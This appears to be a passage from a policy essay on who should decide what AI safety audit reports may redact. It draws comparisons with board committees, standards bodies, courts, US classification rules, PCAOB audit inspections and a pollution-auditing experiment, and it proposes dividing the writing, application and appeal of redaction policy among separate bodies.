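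Charnock and colleagues have partial answers to both. Penalties and security rules would deter leaks, while rotating the embedded staff, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings, would reduce capture. The developer would also keep its right to redact. The two sides could still disagree about whether the one-third figure is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a report could include unresolved disagreements. Readers would then learn that the parties disagreed about publishing the share of unmonitored agents, but not whether it was 3% or 33%.

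Their paper also considers an "exit clause", which would let a developer block every finding as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the audit. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the reports that matter most. The paper ultimately recommends guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication.

### Hazardous details

Some material, such as test questions about weapons, is too dangerous to publish regardless of the developer's commercial interests. For such cases, the Canadian AI Safety Institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should receive enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to repair it.

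The institute also suggests what to publish in place of the dangerous material. An evaluator can explain how it built and checked a set of questions, and perhaps provide harmless invented examples. It can also publish the score and its confidence interval without revealing any questions. In the institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 is only weak evidence that the rival is better. For methods of defeating safeguards, the institute wants evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the published information before deciding what is safe to share.

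The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also matches the amount of detail to the audience, but it allows information about biological risks to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard. The Canadian institute instead makes maximum transparency the default. When experts are unsure about a passage, the Forum's approach would keep it private, while the institute's would tend to publish it.

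A biologist with no stake in the audit could judge the danger of a passage of laboratory advice better than the developer or a general auditor. The developer would still have to provide the context, because the same advice may be harmless in a textbook but dangerous as proof that a model can correct a failed experiment.

### A committee of the board

An independent board committee can read the disputed material without any secret leaving the company, and it has authority over the managers who refused the auditor's request. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already hears disputes in Transluce's pilot, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could receive serious concerns.

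This makes a committee well suited to disputes about the first release. If the developer refuses to show the monitoring code, the committee could order it to let the auditor read the code on the premises within a few days. A mistaken refusal would also be partly reversible, because the auditor could publicly report that the developer had declined the request and ask again.

The committee is a weaker judge of the second release because it may have its own reputation to protect. If it allowed a model's launch because it trusted the monitoring software that the auditor now criticises, the figure of one third would embarrass the committee as well as the managers. Supporters could reply that the committee's directors have legal duties and can hire their own technical advisers. These safeguards are useful, but the public would still rely on part of the company to decide what the public may learn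 about the company.

### A standards body

A standards body can write rules before anyone knows whom they will help in a particular case. It could decide that a developer may withhold the exact threshold of a misuse filter but must always disclose the share of agents it monitors. The developer then couldn't declare that share secret after an auditor found it to be low.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) is one possible model for a body that decides what counts as an acceptable release. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since refocused on the science of evaluation, so it would need a wider mandate to write rules about trade secrets.

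Existing groups on either side could write rules sooner, but each has a stake in what they say. The Frontier Model Forum represents developers, and the AI Evaluator Forum represents evaluators, who benefit from broad access. A joint body might produce vague compromises, and developers might have changed their methods by the time it agreed on a list of secrets. A standards body can reduce the risk of outdated rules by giving each one an expiry date, but it can't rule on every sentence of every report, so someone else would have to apply its rules.

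### A regulator or a court

A regulator can compel a developer to comply, as the European Commission can when it evaluates a model. A regulator also answers, at least indirectly, to the people the audit is meant to protect. In the example, it could read the monitoring code, compare the developer's objection with those of other companies, and order publication of the figure.

Charnock and colleagues note that documents such as board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them, which could make companies reluctant to provide them. Government officials might also prefer to keep a model's weaknesses quiet if their agencies use it.

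Courts are more independent but often slow, and judges may defer to whoever claims the secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three men killed in a bomber crash sought the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it on national security grounds without requiring a judge to read it first. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A later court still declined to find that the government had deceived the judges, partly because details about the aircraft itself might have been sensitive at the time.

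The case shows that judges should read a disputed passage before ruling on it, not that they are unsuited to the task. They can read it in private, with a technical adviser if necessary.

### State secrets in the United States

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets out a system for deciding what the American government may keep secret. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority may make an original decision to classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage its release could cause. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified.

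The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of the law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. AI companies would probably accept a version of the rule about embarrassment. They could hardly accept the rule about competition, because trade secrets exist to keep an advantage over rivals.

People who have requested a document and lost an appeal within the agency can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Government employees with access to a secret can also challenge its classification there. In its first two decades, the panel released more text in well over half of the documents it ruled on. Many of the agencies' refusals were evidently too broad, and a second reader who could see the whole document corrected them.

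The system as a whole has nevertheless produced far too many secrets. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. The government estimated that in 2012, about 2,300 officials with the authority to classify new information made some 73,000 decisions to do so, while other employees applied existing decisions about 95 million times. Officials risk prison for leaking a secret but rarely face any penalty for classifying too much, so the safest choice for an employee in doubt is to classify.

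The appeals panel could not keep up with classification on this scale. It hears only the cases somebody brings, and some appeals have waited for years. Its members also come from the executive branch, including the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, so the government is still reviewing its own decisions to classify.

A developer could easily repeat this history. Its original list of secrets might be short and sensible, but a junior lawyer reviewing an auditor's draft would have a strong incentive to redact too much. An agreement could counter that by requiring a written reason and a named approver for each redaction, and by limiting how long the redaction lasts. It could also charge the developer a fee for each redaction that a judge rejects.

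### Criticism of audit firms

American financial regulation offers a different compromise, in which some criticism stays private only if the criticized firm fixes the problems. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Each inspection report has a public part, which describes failures in particular audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's quality control system go in a private part, which the PCAOB publishes if the firm doesn't fix those problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

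The PCAOB, not the firm, decides whether the firm has fixed the problem. A firm that disagrees can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review the decision.

The PCAOB has carried out this threat against the largest firms. In October 2011, it published its criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008, including that the firm's culture allowed auditors to do too little critical analysis. But investors had waited more than three years to read them. If a firm fixes the problems in time, the public never learns what they were.

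Inspections have not eliminated poor audits. In 2023, the PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it inspected lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, as did 39% in 2024. These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, since inspectors concentrate on risky ones. Confidential inspection plans have also leaked. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, and some of its senior employees obtained lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating on training exams.

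A period for repairs suits some AI findings well. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, the company took less than a day to fix a bug that had left some calls to AI agents unmonitored, according to Charnock and colleagues. But a full year would be far too long in an industry that releases new models every few months.

AI auditors should also avoid the audit system's practice of keeping a criticism secret permanently once the firm has fixed the problem. If a developer repairs its monitoring software after six months, the public still has an interest in knowing that a third of the agents went unmonitored until then. An agreement could require that figure to be published when the software is repaired or on a set date, whichever comes first. AI auditors should instead copy the audit system's rule that someone other than the criticised firm decides whether a repair is adequate.

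### What the sides disagree about

Developers and auditors publicly agree on more than their arguments about redaction suggest. Amodei accepts that developers should not suppress findings for being unfavourable, and GovAI's proposal lets developers redact trade secrets. Both sides also want to keep weapons instructions out of public reports.

They differ over how to act when nobody is sure. Let p be the chance that a passage would cause harm, L the size of that harm, and B the benefit to the public from reading the passage. If one simply compares the expected harm with the benefit, publication is worthwhile when

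pL < B.

Suppose the developer and the auditor agree that publishing the figure of one third has a 10% chance of helping a rival or an attacker, and both value the benefit at 5. The developer puts the possible harm at 100, so it expects a loss of 10 and wants to redact the figure. The auditor puts the harm at 20, so it expects a loss of 2 and wants to publish. More evidence about that probability might not settle the matter, because the parties mainly disagree about the size of the harm. Part of that disagreement is about whose losses count, since a company's loss to a rival may not be a loss to the public.

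The sides also have different ideas of what an audit is for. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for outside assessments. One is to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and for this work it makes sense for the developer to control the result, as any client would. The other two are to confirm the developer's findings and to test its claims with independent methods, which matter to outsiders as well. OpenAI says it invites outside experts partly to foster trust, and a developer's control over the report works against that aim. Many arguments about redaction may persist because a single contract covers both a service to the developer and a check on it.

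Whoever writes the policy needs to set in advance how to weigh a company's losses against the public's. A judge who hears a single dispute can estimate p, perhaps with an expert's help, but would be making policy one case at a time if they also chose the weights.

### Dividing the work

One way to do this is to have one body write the policy, another apply it and a third hear disputes. The following version is new and untested, although it borrows from GovAI's proposal and from the two older systems:

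| Task | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | A standards body with members from developers, evaluators and the public, subject to a regulator's approval | The same body |
| Apply it | The developer, which must grant each request or give the auditor a written reason | The auditor, which writes the report after the developer has marked passages on listed grounds |
| Hear disputes | The board committee within a few days, then the regulator | An independent panel with technical advisers, then a court |

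In the example, the developer would refuse to show its monitoring code, saying the code could help a rival. The board committee might let the auditor read it on a company computer without taking a copy. When the auditor drafted its report, the developer would flag the one-third figure as a security risk. The panel would read the full draft and might delay the figure's release for 30 days while the developer fixed the software. The panel could not change the auditor's conclusion that the monitoring was inadequate.

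Different bodies judge the two releases because mistakes in each have different effects. If the committee wrongly denies access, the auditor can appeal and tell readers what it did not see. If the panel wrongly publishes a secret, no one can make it secret again, and if it wrongly redacts something, the public may remain unaware of a danger. The second release therefore justifies a slower and more independent procedure.

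Developers could object that this is too elaborate for a six-week pilot. That is a fair objection to the panel, which a small audit might replace with one arbitrator whom both sides accept. A harder problem is that developers can refuse the whole arrangement as long as audits are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of reports to government could lead developers to refuse. The committee could start work under a contract, but the regulator's role would probably need a law.

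### When the developer chooses the auditor

Such a division could still fail if the developer chooses the auditor and supplies everything the auditor sees. The panel hears only the disputes that someone brings to it, and an auditor who hopes for another contract may accept a doubtful redaction without complaint. The absence of disputes would then look like evidence that the system was working. In the terms of robust declassification, the developer would influence the second release by choosing who makes it.

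Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be more willing to commission one-off assessments when they expect favourable findings. Apollo Research accepts payment from developers it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the outcome. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but the two plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms they have yet to settle. There is no sign that this plan has influenced Transluce, but any evaluator in its position, even an unpaid one, would have a reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer.

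Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Smoke measurements are also much easier to check than judgements about an AI model's intentions.

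Random assignment would be difficult for AI because so few organisations are qualified to do the audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which makes the shortage worse. A more practical rule might let the developer choose an auditor from an approved list, but require it to keep that auditor for several years and pay through a fund it does not control. The developer then couldn't punish a critical report by hiring another auditor the following year. Long terms increase the risk that auditors become too friendly with the developer, so individual staff would still need to rotate. Another model is nuclear power, where the American regulator stations at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. This removes the operator's choice, but it requires a government with enough experts to send.

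The panel could also check some redactions at random instead of relying on complaints. If a developer made 40 redactions in a year and eight were improper, a random check of ten would find at least one improper redaction about 92% of the time, even if the auditor had objected to none of them. These checks would only cover passages that an auditor had written. They would not reveal a request that the auditor never made or a file that the developer never mentioned, so the panel would also need the power to inspect the developer's records without waiting for an auditor to ask.
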